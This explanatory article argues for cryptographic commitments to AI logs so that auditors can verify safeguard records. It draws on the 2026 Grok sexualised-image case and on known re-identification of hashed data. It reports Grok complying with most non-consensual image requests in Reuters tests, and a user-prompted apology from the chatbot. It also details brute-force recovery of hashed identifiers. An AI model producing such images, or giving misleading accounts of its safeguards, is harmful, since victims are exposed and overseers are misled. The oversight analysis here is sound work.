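# Commitments to records of AI interactions: verifying logs without exposing their contents

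## What is logged, who checks it, and what a commitment does

Providers, the companies that run AI systems, keep logs of how people use those systems. Each log entry, or record, typically holds the user's request (the prompt), the system's output, the time, a user identifier, and the safeguard settings, meaning the filters, classifiers, thresholds and policies that applied to that exchange. An auditor is anyone outside the provider who checks the log, whether a regulator, a court, a hired firm or an academic researcher.

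A cryptographic commitment is a short value that the provider computes from a record and publishes. It commits the provider to the record's contents without revealing them. An auditor who is later given the record can repeat the computation to check whether the record has changed since the provider published the value. Cryptographers have studied commitments since the early 1980s, but proposals to apply them to AI logs are much more recent.

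Commitments are needed because logs sit in files and databases that the provider controls. An employee with the right access can delete a line, insert a refusal that never happened or change a filter level from "off" to "strict", and the edited log may look no different from the original. Publishing every record immediately would let anyone keep a copy and detect later edits, but it would also expose what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, lawsuits and neighbours.

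In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a scenario in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many current deployments, they write, this information is spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a chronological audit trail that is "tamper-evident", meaning that later changes can be detected. Commitments are one way to make a trail tamper-evident.

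### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

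On 14 January X's safety team announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the restriction also covered paying subscribers, and that X blocked such images in Grok on X where they are illegal. The European Commission replied that it would "carefully assess these changes".

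The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot from outside. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January. xAI may have tightened Grok's restrictions between the two rounds, but with so few prompts the drop could also be chance. Neither company answered when Reuters asked what had changed. The results do not directly contradict X's announcement, which covered the Grok account and Grok within X, because Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not reach Grok's own app or website.

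The refusals were as hard to interpret as the failures. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no reply, a generic error, or a picture of somebody else, so it can be hard to tell from the outside whether a safeguard worked or a server malfunctioned. Grok's own explanations didn't help, because text that a model produces on request is poor evidence of how its operator configured it. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quoted the chatbot's posts about "lapses in safeguards", but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that a user had prompted Grok to write its widely shared apology and that xAI itself had said nothing.

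Outsiders could therefore count what Grok posted in public, but they could not see how many requests it had refused, what filter settings applied on a given day, or what it made for users in private. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) cites this gap as the reason for its proposed standard for logging refusals. It argues that the gap also hurts honest providers, because a provider that did refuse a request cannot prove it. The proposal is an individual's working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and it has no known implementation outside Kamimura's own organisation.

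Regulators have powers that reporters lack. The Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) sent X legally binding requests for information, which a company must answer accurately and completely or risk a fine. According to its *Transparency notice* (2026), Ofcom also planned to research X and Grok from its own accounts and devices in February and March, much as the reporters had done. Neither inquiry has produced a decision. Ofcom's was still open in mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, described the Commission's as unfinished on 3 December. She adds that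 X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, without naming Grok as a risk in any of them.

An order to preserve documents protects only what exists when it arrives, and doesn't show whether anyone altered the documents earlier. X may well have kept accurate logs throughout, but a regulator who receives them in March has to trust that they haven't changed since January. If X had published commitments to its records in January, the regulator could check.

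### Who is asking for audits

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to log events automatically so that regulators can verify how a system operated. "High-risk" is a legal class that depends mostly on use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so many chatbot conversations fall outside it. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the date for systems that are high-risk because of their use is now 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, it is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

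Illinois has gone further on outside checking. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries. The bill also sets rules on auditors' access and on retaining audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audits check compliance with a law mainly about catastrophic risk, and an auditor might never open a chat log. But an auditor would want records to check a developer's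 claim that a given safeguard was running on a given date.

Article 12 requires logs but not commitments to them, so a provider can meet the record-keeping duty with records that only it can vouch for.

### An example record

Suppose that a user asks an image generator for something its filters do not allow, and the system refuses. The record has four fields, plus a time and a user identifier:

| Field | Value |
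|---|---|
| Prompt | "Show my neighbour in a bikini" |
| Output | "I can't help with that request." |
| Filter level | strict |
| Risk score | 0.94 |
| Time | 14 January 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
| User identifier | 48213907 |

The filter level records the safeguard settings, and the risk score records their result. The score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the request is to break the rules. The score of 0.94 comes from a sample refusal in Kamimura, in a category for intimate images made without consent. The other values are invented.

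### Hashes and commitments

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, the weakest function that Kamimura permits, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The calculation is quick and always gives the same result for the same input. The SHA-256 digest of the word "test" begins with 9f86d081 on every computer, and changing one letter gives a digest with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The general method, trying inputs until two give the same digest, takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is far beyond the capacity of all existing computers combined.

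A commitment scheme can be written as a function c = Commit(m, r), where m is the data, r is secret randomness (which some schemes leave out) and c is the commitment. The pair (m, r) is the opening. In the life of one record, four things happen:

1. The provider writes the record in an agreed format and computes c from it.
2. The provider publishes c somewhere that it cannot quietly alter afterwards. One such place is a transparency service, an append-only log that registers signed statements and returns a receipt for each.
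3. Months later an auditor asks about the record, and the provider hands over the opening.
4. The auditor computes Commit(m, r) and compares the result with the published c.

The agreed format matters because "0.94" and "0.940" are the same number but have unrelated digests. The timing of the second step also matters, because the provider can rewrite a record freely until it publishes the commitment. Kamimura suggests that providers register their records once a day for a basic deployment, within minutes for a regulated one, and within seconds for the most demanding.

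If the two values match, the record has not changed since publication, but it may have been false when it was written. In Kamimura's words, the log establishes "that a refusal was claimed and when, not that the refusal was correct". A match also doesn't show whether the provider left other requests out of the log.

Cryptographers require a commitment to be binding and hiding. It is binding if nobody can feasibly find two openings with different data for the same c. It is hiding if a reader can learn nothing useful about m from c before the opening. Hiding is usually defined through a game in which an adversary picks two messages and the committer secretly tosses a coin to choose one, commits to it and shows the adversary the commitment. The scheme is hiding if the adversary cannot identify the chosen message noticeably more often than half the time.

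A plain hash is the simplest candidate for a commitment, with no r and with c as just the digest of the data. It binds very well. To swap the example record for one with a different filter level, the provider would need two records with the same digest, and it would fail to find them even if it started looking before committing to either.

A plain hash, however, always fails the hiding game. The adversary hashes both messages, sees which digest matches, and wins every time. Suppose the provider publishes a digest of the filter level alone, and the filter has three levels, "off", "standard" and "strict". Anyone can hash the three words and compare. This is brute-force recovery, and it works without reversing the hash function. A plain hash therefore does not protect data that a reader can guess, even though the common assurance that hashes "cannot be reversed" is correct.

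How much protection a plain hash gives therefore depends on how many guesses it takes to find the true value. Min-entropy measures this as −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of the most likely value, and a lower min-entropy means the field is easier to guess. If 90 per cent of all records have the filter level "strict", that field has a min-entropy of about 0.15 bits, and a reader who guesses "strict" is right nine times in ten. A secret key of 128 random bits has a min-entropy of 128 bits, which makes guessing it impractical.

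### Three adversaries

The Grok case suggests the provider as an adversary, since it may want to alter its records after a scandal to make a filter look stricter than it was. Binding prevents this if the commitment has left the provider's control by then. Kamimura acknowledges that the draft offers no defence against a system that bypasses the log or a provider that colludes with the transparency service.

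Members of the public who read the commitments are a different kind of threat, and only hiding, not binding, protects against them. They might be journalists, competitors, or people who want to know what a former partner has been asking a chatbot. They have unlimited time to study the commitments, because these must stay public to be useful, possibly long after the provider has erased the records behind them.

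To check that the filter was set to "strict" when the system refused the example request, an auditor needs the filter level, the time and perhaps the score, but not the user's identity or the wording of the prompt. If the provider can only open the whole record, the auditor sees those too, and so does anyone who later steals or subpoenas the auditor's files. The provider therefore needs selective disclosure, the ability to open some fields while keeping the rest hidden. The hidden fields must then stay secret even from an auditor who knows all the others and can use them to guess better than a stranger could.

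Auditors also have information to keep secret, such as their test questions. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, where Google could not read the test questions and the evaluators could not read the model's weights. MINT Research notes some gaps, including that Google's own services sign and verify the enclave's attestation. An audit could combine such a test of how a model answers new questions today with a commitment to a log of what a system did for its users in the past.

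### Which fields are easy to guess

In the example record, the filter level is the easiest field to guess because it has only three possible values. The risk score is not much harder. Rounded to two decimals, it can take 101 values, and fewer in practice, because a system that refuses high-risk requests will mostly record high scores with its refusals. The output, a refusal, is nearly as easy to guess because systems tend to refuse in stock phrases. If the system had complied, the output would have been a new image, and an outsider could not have guessed its exact bytes.

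Prompts vary more than any other field in how easy they are to guess. A stranger could not guess a long letter full of private detail, but could guess a short request or one that thousands of people have copied from a forum. Someone who already has the exact text, for instance from a screenshot, can check whether it is in the log without guessing. A reader who knows the day can find the time to the nearest second by trying at most 86,400 values, which is trivial for a computer.

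If the provider hashes all six fields together, a stranger has far more combinations to try. But a reader who already knows most of the fields only has to guess the rest, so the protection depends on how little the reader knows.

Correctly guessing the user identifier does the most harm, because it ties everything else in the record to a person. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. Email addresses and telephone numbers come from larger sets but are still guessable, because lists of real ones circulate widely. Researchers have recovered hashed identifiers of these kinds many times.

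## How hashed personal data has been re-identified

In the best-known cases, researchers recovered hashed personal data by brute force, without breaking a hash function. They used the same method that exposes a filter level with three settings, but on much longer lists of possible values. Once someone has computed the digests for such a list, they can look up later digests made with the same function almost instantly.

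*Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), an analysis of a record-linkage scheme at Britain's Office for National Statistics, states that a hash is hard to reverse only if the possible inputs are equally likely and too numerous to try. It puts the minimum at 2<sup>112</sup> inputs. None of the office's entries had close to that many possible values, and hashed names were trivial to reverse because there are fairly few names and most are public knowledge.

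Familiar identifiers fall far below that minimum:

| Value | Possible values | Bits (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxi or taxi driver's licence number | 24 million | 25 |
| Eight-digit user identifier, as in the example record | 100 million | 27 |
| US social security number (nine digits) | 1 billion | 30 |
| IPv4 address, the older kind of internet address | 4.3 billion | 32 |
| North American phone number | 10 billion | 33 |
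| Hardware address of a network device, in the ranges assigned to manufacturers | about 320 billion | 38 |
| Minimum for a hash that is hard to reverse | about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 112 |

Even these counts overstate the difficulty, because a guesser can skip values that nobody uses and start with the most common ones. *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012), a post by Ed Felten for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called hashing "vastly overrated" as a way of making data anonymous. Two years later, New York City released a large dataset that relied on hashing to hide identities.

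### The New York taxi records

In March 2014 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission answered a freedom-of-information request from Chris Whong with records of more than 173 million taxi trips made in 2013, according to Salinger Privacy's *Bradley Cooper's taxi ride* (2015). Each record gave the times and places at which a trip began and ended, and the tip. The commission had replaced the driver's licence number and the medallion number, which identifies the cab and appears on its roof, with their digests under MD5, an older hash function. Whong put the data online.

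Someone on Reddit then noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an incredible amount of business. FlowingData's *Lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014) quotes the software developer Vijay Pandurangan, who suspected a data error and thought the driver's digest, which began with CFCD2084, looked familiar. It was the MD5 digest of the character "0", presumably a placeholder for a missing licence number. He now knew that the commission had used MD5 to disguise all the other licence numbers.

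Pandurangan worked out that the formats of the two numbers left about 24 million possibilities. He computed all their digests in less than two minutes and de-anonymised the entire dataset within an hour. He estimated that anyone could identify the driver of every trip in under two hours, since public lists match licence numbers to drivers' names. StatsChat's *Slightly too Open Data* (2014) attributes the failure to how much readers already knew about the numbers.

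The taxi records did not name passengers, but journalists identified some of them. *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* (Reardon, Egelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the journalists used photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. They read the medallion number off the vehicle, hashed it and found the trip with the matching hash. They didn't need a list of every possible number because they already knew the one they wanted. The media concluded from one such trip that the actor Bradley Cooper was a bad tipper, which his publicist denied.

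The commission could not take the records back once they were online. Reardon and colleagues point out that it could have given each cab a random number and deleted the list matching cabs to numbers. Nobody could then have computed a cab's number from its medallion. Someone with a photograph taken at a known time and place might still have found the trip, because the data included pickup times and locations.

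### Why a stronger hash function does not help

Pandurangan's method would also have worked on SHA-256 digests, because it did not use any of MD5's known weaknesses, such as the possibility of constructing two inputs with the same digest.

Measurements on Wi-Fi devices show that the choice of hash function matters little. In 2014, phones regularly broadcast their MAC address, a 48-bit number unique to the device, whenever Wi-Fi was on. Some companies used sensors in shops to record these addresses and track customers' movements. *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers* (Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux, 2014) reviewed the policies of 15 such companies. Several relied on hashing to anonymize the addresses, and an industry code of conduct mentioned it as a way to "de-personalize" data.

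A MAC address is a 48-bit number, which allows about 281 trillion values, but its first half is a prefix that identifies the manufacturer, and only about 0.1 per cent of the possible prefixes were in use. That left around 2<sup>38</sup> addresses. Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014) gives almost the same count and estimates that a complete table of addresses and digests would fill about 8.5 terabytes. Demir and colleagues then collected more than 15,000 addresses in public places and found only 859 prefixes among them, 87 of which covered half the devices. By trying the most common prefixes first, they cut the average search to about 2<sup>30</sup> guesses, roughly 262,000 times fewer than the number of possible 48-bit values.

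In their test on 1,000 hashed addresses, recovering 99 per cent took 7 seconds with MD5, 11 seconds with SHA-1 and 160 seconds with SHA-512. SHA-512 took longer because it is slower to compute, not because its digest is four times as long as MD5's. Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient* that they could recover all MAC addresses hashed with SHA-256 in 13 minutes and 22 seconds.

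A longer digest makes it harder to find two inputs that share one, which binding requires, but it doesn't increase the number of inputs a guesser has to try. If anything, it makes the guesser more certain that a match is correct. According to *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, the best privacy a hash function can offer is an anonymity set, where a value is hidden among others with the same digest. With a long digest, practically no two real addresses share one, so each address is alone in its set.

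Hashed data is easiest to reverse when the field has only two possible values. Reardon and colleagues note that Facebook hashes users' gender, recorded as "m" or "f", and presents this as a privacy measure. Every user's digest is therefore one of two, and anyone can compute both.

A slower hash function helps somewhat because each guess takes longer. Password systems use functions designed to be slow, but Reardon and colleagues explain that this only gives users time to change their passwords after a leak. People cannot change their date of birth, and few would change their phone number. Demir and colleagues also considered slow functions for MAC addresses and judged that faster computers would eventually make them ineffective.

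### Phone numbers

A hashed value can take far fewer guesses to find than its length suggests. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, give an example in their technical paper *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). A company hashes Spanish mobile numbers to 64-bit digests. With its country code and plus sign, each number has 12 characters and takes up 96 bits. The hash seems irreversible because a 64-bit digest cannot hold 96 bits of information, so some would have to be lost.

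However, most of those 96 bits carry no information. The paper narrows the possibilities step by step:

| What the guesser takes into account | Numbers left | Bits (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven digits and one other symbol | 2 trillion | 41 |
| The number is Spanish | 1 billion | 30 |
| It is a mobile number, so it starts with 6 or 7 | 200 million | 28 |
| Spain has fewer than 60 million mobile lines | 60 million | 26 |
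| The largest operator has fewer than 20 million | 20 million | 24 |

(The paper gives 20 bits for the last step, but 20 million values come to about 24.) A guesser with a list of that operator's numbers could hash them all on a desktop computer in less than 20 seconds. The digest is now far longer than the information in it, so almost every number has its own digest. The company needs this uniqueness to use the digest as an identifier, but it also lets a guesser be sure of a match.

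The AEPD paper adds that any information stored with a digest can narrow the search further. If a file holds a person's identity-card number next to their hashed phone number, a guesser can look up the person and try the numbers associated with them. Some of the Wi-Fi trackers made a similar mistake by storing the manufacturer's name with each hashed address, which would have shown a guesser which prefixes to try. Even a digest's position in a table or its entry date can connect it to other files, and commitments in a log of AI records have both a position and a date.

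Earlier versions of Taco Bell's Canadian website sent hashed phone numbers to Meta. To show how little the hashing protected them, Reardon and colleagues computed the SHA-256 digests of all ten billion possible North American numbers. The resulting table takes up about 420 gigabytes, and anyone who has it can look up any hashed number from the region.

When somebody installs a messaging app, it often uploads their address book to find out which of their contacts already use the service. Some messengers, including Signal, hashed the phone numbers before uploading them so that the provider would not see the originals. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues point out in *All the Numbers are US* (2021) that the provider could most likely reverse the hashes anyway because there are so few phone numbers, and conclude that hashing brings no gain in privacy.

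The researchers also showed that outsiders without any digests could exploit the small number of possible phone numbers by asking the services, in bulk, which numbers had accounts. With very few resources, they queried 10 per cent of US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and all of them on Signal. After they reported this, Signal reduced the number of queries it allowed and WhatsApp began to deploy new defences, according to TU Darmstadt's *WhatsApp, Signal & Co*. Both changes make bulk queries harder for outsiders, but a limit on queries does not stop a provider from reversing digests it already holds.

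### Email addresses

Guessing works well against hashed email addresses, because many people choose an address that resembles their own name and billions of real addresses have leaked. It works even though nobody can list every possible address, since addresses vary in length and people can choose almost any name.

Gravatar, a widely used service that supplies profile pictures to other websites, makes it possible to identify a person from a digest without any guessing. A participating site hashes a user's email address and uses the digest to fetch the picture. The same digest leads to the user's public profile, which can include a full name, a phone number and links to social media. Gravatar's privacy policy nevertheless lists hashed email addresses under "deidentified information". WordPress users get a Gravatar account automatically, so some may not know they have one. Reardon and colleagues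 came across the service while searching websites for the digests of their own email addresses.

The team then measured how many addresses a guesser can recover from data that companies actually sell. Four data brokers gave them free samples with a total of 6,040,775 hashed email addresses. Each came with the advertising identifier of a phone, and some also with GPS coordinates. The researchers tried guesses from four sources:

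| Source of the guesses | Hashed addresses tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 billion addresses from six data breaches | 6.04 million | 42% |
| 5.7 billion addresses held by the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned | 1.1 million | 88% |
| Invented addresses built from names, words and numbers | random samples | more than 50% |
| Methods from research on password guessing | 6.04 million | 97% |

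They found the first list online in an hour or two. They estimate that it holds 30 to 40 per cent of all email addresses, which fits the 42 per cent they recovered with it. The password researchers reached 97 per cent in days. The invented addresses suggest that a person can be exposed without ever having been in a data breach, although the team based its patterns partly on leaked addresses.

The four brokers were the ones willing to hand over data without a contract, so they were not a random sample. But the recovery rates with the first list were similar for all four, between 41 and 54 per cent, and the data looked much like what other brokers advertise. The recovered addresses included 457 from the US Army, five from the National Security Agency and 246 from Proton Mail, a provider that markets itself on privacy. The team emailed a random selection of the recovered addresses, and 369 people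 completed a survey. Of the 353 who answered a question about whether they had agreed to the sale of their data, only three remembered doing so.

Princeton CITP's *Four cents to deanonymize* describes companies that reverse hashed email addresses for a fee. One promised to recover 70 per cent of them, and another claimed to have reversed nearly three million in a single project. Reardon and colleagues found a broker offering 650 million email addresses along with names, street addresses and birthdates. The broker listed each address's digest under three different hash functions, so a buyer with a hashed address only needs to search for it.

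Shortly after the study began, the FTC sued the broker Kochava over its sale of location data, and many other brokers suddenly demanded confidentiality agreements before they would share a sample. They did not become more cautious about hashing. The agreements made it harder for researchers to examine the data but did not protect people whose hashed addresses the brokers had already sold.

### Following people without knowing their names

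A digest can also identify someone without being reversed. Hashing the same name or number gives the same digest, so all of one person's entries stay linked. The Reddit user who spotted the improbably busy taxi driver did not know whose licence number had been hashed, only that the same digest appeared on a great many trips.

Two companies that hash email addresses with the same function get the same digest for the same customer, so they can combine what they know about that person. In *No, Hashing Still Doesn't Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), the FTC warned that data that singles out a user can still harm that person.

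Advertisers use hashed email addresses to identify people. When a visitor to the health website WebMD signs up for its newsletter, TikTok's code on the page hashes the email address and sends the digest to TikTok with the page's URL, which can contain the visitor's search terms. TikTok then matches the digest to its own users. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster says in its privacy policy that it anonymises email addresses by hashing them and then matches them with other identifiers. The policy includes a sample digest, which Reardon and colleagues reversed to example@gmail.com on their first guess. They also report that Meta has argued in one lawsuit that hashing makes data anonymous, and in another that it does not.

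Hashed email addresses can also undo other protections. A phone's advertising identifier is a large random number that nobody could guess, and the phone's owner can replace it at any time. But if a broker has paired both the old and new identifiers with the same hashed email address, the broker can tell that they belong to one person.

Once somebody has linked a person's entries, their contents may reveal who the person is. AOL once released its users' searches with an arbitrary number in place of each username, so there was no digest to reverse. But many people had searched for their own names, and others could be identified from a combination of searches. Location data is just as revealing. Reardon and colleagues cite a study by de Montjoye and colleagues of one and a half million people's movements, in which four random observations were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

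A hashed user identifier in an AI log can also expose the user, even if nobody can guess the identifier. If each record shows the identifier's plain hash, an auditor can gather all of one user's records, and the prompts that the provider reveals could identify that user much as AOL's searches did. Replacing the identifier with a fixed random number would not prevent this, because the records could still be linked by that number. Hashing the identifier with a fresh secret salt for each record would prevent the linking, because the same identifier would then have a different digest each time.

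## Plain hashes of prompts, outputs and safeguard settings in current logging proposals

Several published formats for tamper-evident AI logs use plain hashes in place of sensitive text. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless updated. They build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a design for transparency services that the IETF published in final form in June 2026. The logging formats are not standards and can still change.

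### Refusals

Kamimura's format, last revised on 24 October 2026, logs each interaction as two entries. The first, ATTEMPT, records that a request arrived, and the provider has to create it before any safety check starts. The second records the outcome as DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a completed request or ERROR for a malfunction.

Every ATTEMPT must include a prompt-hash, the digest of the prompt. The provider must not store the prompt, because Kamimura does not want the log to become a repository of harmful content. An ATTEMPT can also include an actor-hash for whoever made the request and hashes of any images they uploaded, and a GENERATE entry can include an output-hash. Everything else is readable. This includes the time, the names of the model and the content policy and, for refusals, a risk category, a risk score and a short reason.

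In this format, the example record's prompt would be replaced by a 64-character digest, while the risk score of 0.94 would stay readable. The wording of the refusal would not be recorded, since DENY entries have no output-hash. The filter level would appear only indirectly, through the name of a policy.

Kamimura does not call for a salt or a key in any of these hashes. In the draft's sample entry, the digest of an uploaded image begins with 9f86d081, as does the SHA-256 digest of the word "test", so it is presumably a placeholder. Anyone who has seen that digest before can recognise it, as Pandurangan recognised the digest of "0" in the taxi data.

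Whether the actor-hash is safe depends on what the provider hashes. Kamimura recommends pseudonymous identifiers, with the list that links them to people kept separately under access control. Nobody could guess a long random pseudonym, but a hashed eight-digit account number would be no safer than the hashed identifiers that researchers have already reversed.

Kamimura acknowledges that someone with a dictionary of prompts could compare hashes to find out which prompt a user sent. The draft lists three mitigations: access controls on queries, rate limits and time-limited retention. Access controls and rate limits help only while the entries stay behind an interface that enforces them, not once somebody has a copy. The draft allows for such copies by describing an "Evidence Pack" of entries that a provider can submit to a regulator or outside auditor.

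Limiting retention would help more, but the draft suggests minimum retention periods of six months for a basic deployment, two years for a regulated one and five years for the most demanding. Providers that aim for the most accountability would therefore expose their hashes the longest.

The format has no known outside implementation, so these weaknesses have probably not harmed anyone yet. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence recorded in it.

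### Actions by AI agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes records for AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments, trading or deciding on credit. Each record must include an input_hash and an outcome_hash, the SHA-256 digests of what the agent received and what it produced. The record also has hashes of the inputs and outputs of every tool the agent used. Some of these inputs and outputs will be easier to guess than a typical prompt, because a call to a payment service may contain little more than an account number and an amount.

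The format has a separate mechanism for personal data, which Emirdag describes in a companion document, *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026). Before signing a record, the provider's software computes the SHA-256 digest of the sensitive field, replaces the field's value with a marker and adds a "redaction receipt". The receipt contains the digest, the field's name, the policy that required the redaction and the time. Someone who has the original value can later prove that it was the one removed.

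Redaction is meant to keep personal information from the transparency service, but the service still receives the digest. The digest covers a single field, often a short one, which is identified in the receipt. A redacted phone number would be no harder to recover than the hashed ones that Taco Bell's website sent to Meta. The format also requires at least one receipt for payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data, where the removed values are most likely to be personal.

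The April version of the draft relies on access control to protect these digests. Its privacy section requires access to records to be "permissioned and purpose-limited" and warns that times and sequence numbers can reveal how active an agent is. It does not discuss guessing, and neither document mentions a salt or a key for the redacted value. A revised draft, co-authored by D. Feichtinger, followed on 12 October 2026 and may differ on this point.

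*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) also uses SHA-256 digests of an agent's inputs and outputs but is much more cautious about guessable values. Mih warns that a dictionary attack can recover a short identifier or a value in a small set from its digest, and advises providers to add a salt for each customer or keep such values in a private document. Mih bars user identifiers and account names from the record, even as digests: "Identity MUST be excluded, not digested." This is because nobody can retract a record after committing to it, so a mistake would be permanent.

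The three drafts compare as follows:

| | Kamimura (October) | Emirdag (April) | Mih (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or input | Hash, required | Hash, required | Hash |
| Output | Hash, optional, none for refusals | Hash, required | Hash |
| User identifier | Hash, optional | Readable, optional | Forbidden, even as a hash |
| Safeguard settings | Name of the policy | References to policies | Label for each configuration |
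| Protection against guessing | Access controls, rate limits, limited retention | Access controls | Salt or private document for guessable values |

Mih's draft is further along than Kamimura's, since Mih's company has published software for its format in four programming languages and runs a public transparency service. But Mih classes prompts with the content that providers should log as a digest, and short prompts can also be guessed, so a provider would have to apply the advice about salts to its prompts as well.

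Some designs record the text itself instead of using hashes to hide it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, put the full prompts and outputs into a signed record and restrict who can read it. They reviewed eleven legal and industry frameworks and concluded that all the AI-specific ones require providers to record inputs and outputs. If they are right, a provider that logs only hashes would still have to keep the text somewhere else. Their approach removes the guessing problem, but only because everyone with access to a record can read all of it.

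### Safeguard settings

Hashing several safeguard settings together can still leave them easy to guess, because each has so few possible values. A configuration with a three-level filter, four on/off switches and one threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 3 × 2<sup>4</sup> × 101 = 4,848 possible values, which a computer can try almost instantly.

This matters only if the settings are secret, and in one published design they are not. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) describes an audit of services that search a customer's documents before answering a question. The service adds random noise to its search scores so that answers reveal little about whether any one document is in the collection. Before the audit period begins, the provider publishes a single hash of its privacy settings, including the amount of noise and the largest group of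 colluding accounts that the privacy guarantee covers.

Anyone could guess many of these values, but Burnat calls the privacy parameters public and uses the hash only to stop the provider from changing the settings afterwards. The random seed that generates the noise must stay secret, because an auditor who knew it could subtract the noise and see the true scores. Burnat therefore requires the seed to have at least 256 random bits and keeps it hidden from the auditor even after the audit ends. The provider uses a plain hash for both the settings and the seed, which is adequate in each case.

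A provider may have good reason to keep a filter's threshold secret, since users who know it could keep their requests just below it. A plain hash would not hide the threshold. It would also show when the setting changed, because the digest stays the same from record to record until then. Seeing that change can be useful to outsiders. If xAI had published digests of Grok's settings, a new digest on 14 January would have supported X's announcement that it had changed something.

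The logging drafts mostly name the safeguard settings without committing to them. Kamimura's sample entry identifies its policy as "content-safety-v2" but does not commit to the policy's contents. A provider could lower a threshold, keep the label and still pass every check in the draft. Mih's draft forbids providers from reusing a label after changing the configuration, but an auditor cannot detect a violation from the label alone. The thresholds stay in the provider's private document, and the June version of Mih's draft leaves open how an auditor would authenticate that document.

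A hash of the complete policy, including its thresholds, would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a filter was strict on a given day. Outsiders could not guess the policy if it runs to several pages of unpublished text. But an auditor or former employee who has the whole document except one number could find that number by trying each possible value.

### How predictable real prompts are

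Researchers who clean up collections of real conversations have reported a lot of repetition.

Exact repeats matter most because they have the same digest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare different models' answers. Rates of exact duplication within a month were "generally high", and many prompts recurred from one month to the next.

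Much of the other evidence comes from WildChat, a public dataset built by giving people free access to chatbots in return for permission to share their conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in 81,196 of these conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes large families of nearly identical prompts from automated programs that generate images or label data. In a later, larger release of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in activity to such programs sending templated requests for tasks like translation.

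Two prompts from the same template have different digests if the inserted text differs, but a reader who knows the template only has to guess that text to match a digest, and it may be a single name or sentence. Templates are probably more common in WildChat than in ordinary chats, because free access attracts people who want to run automated jobs. But commercial providers also sell access to software developers, whose programs are likely to send templated requests too.

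Individual users also repeat themselves. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 ChatGPT users ran a program on their own computers that compared their past queries, more than 27,000 in all. On average, 31 per cent of a person's queries closely resembled an earlier one. The sample was small. The program matched queries by meaning, so most of the similar queries may have had different digests. Someone who has read a person's earlier prompts would still have a good idea of which guesses to try against a digest.

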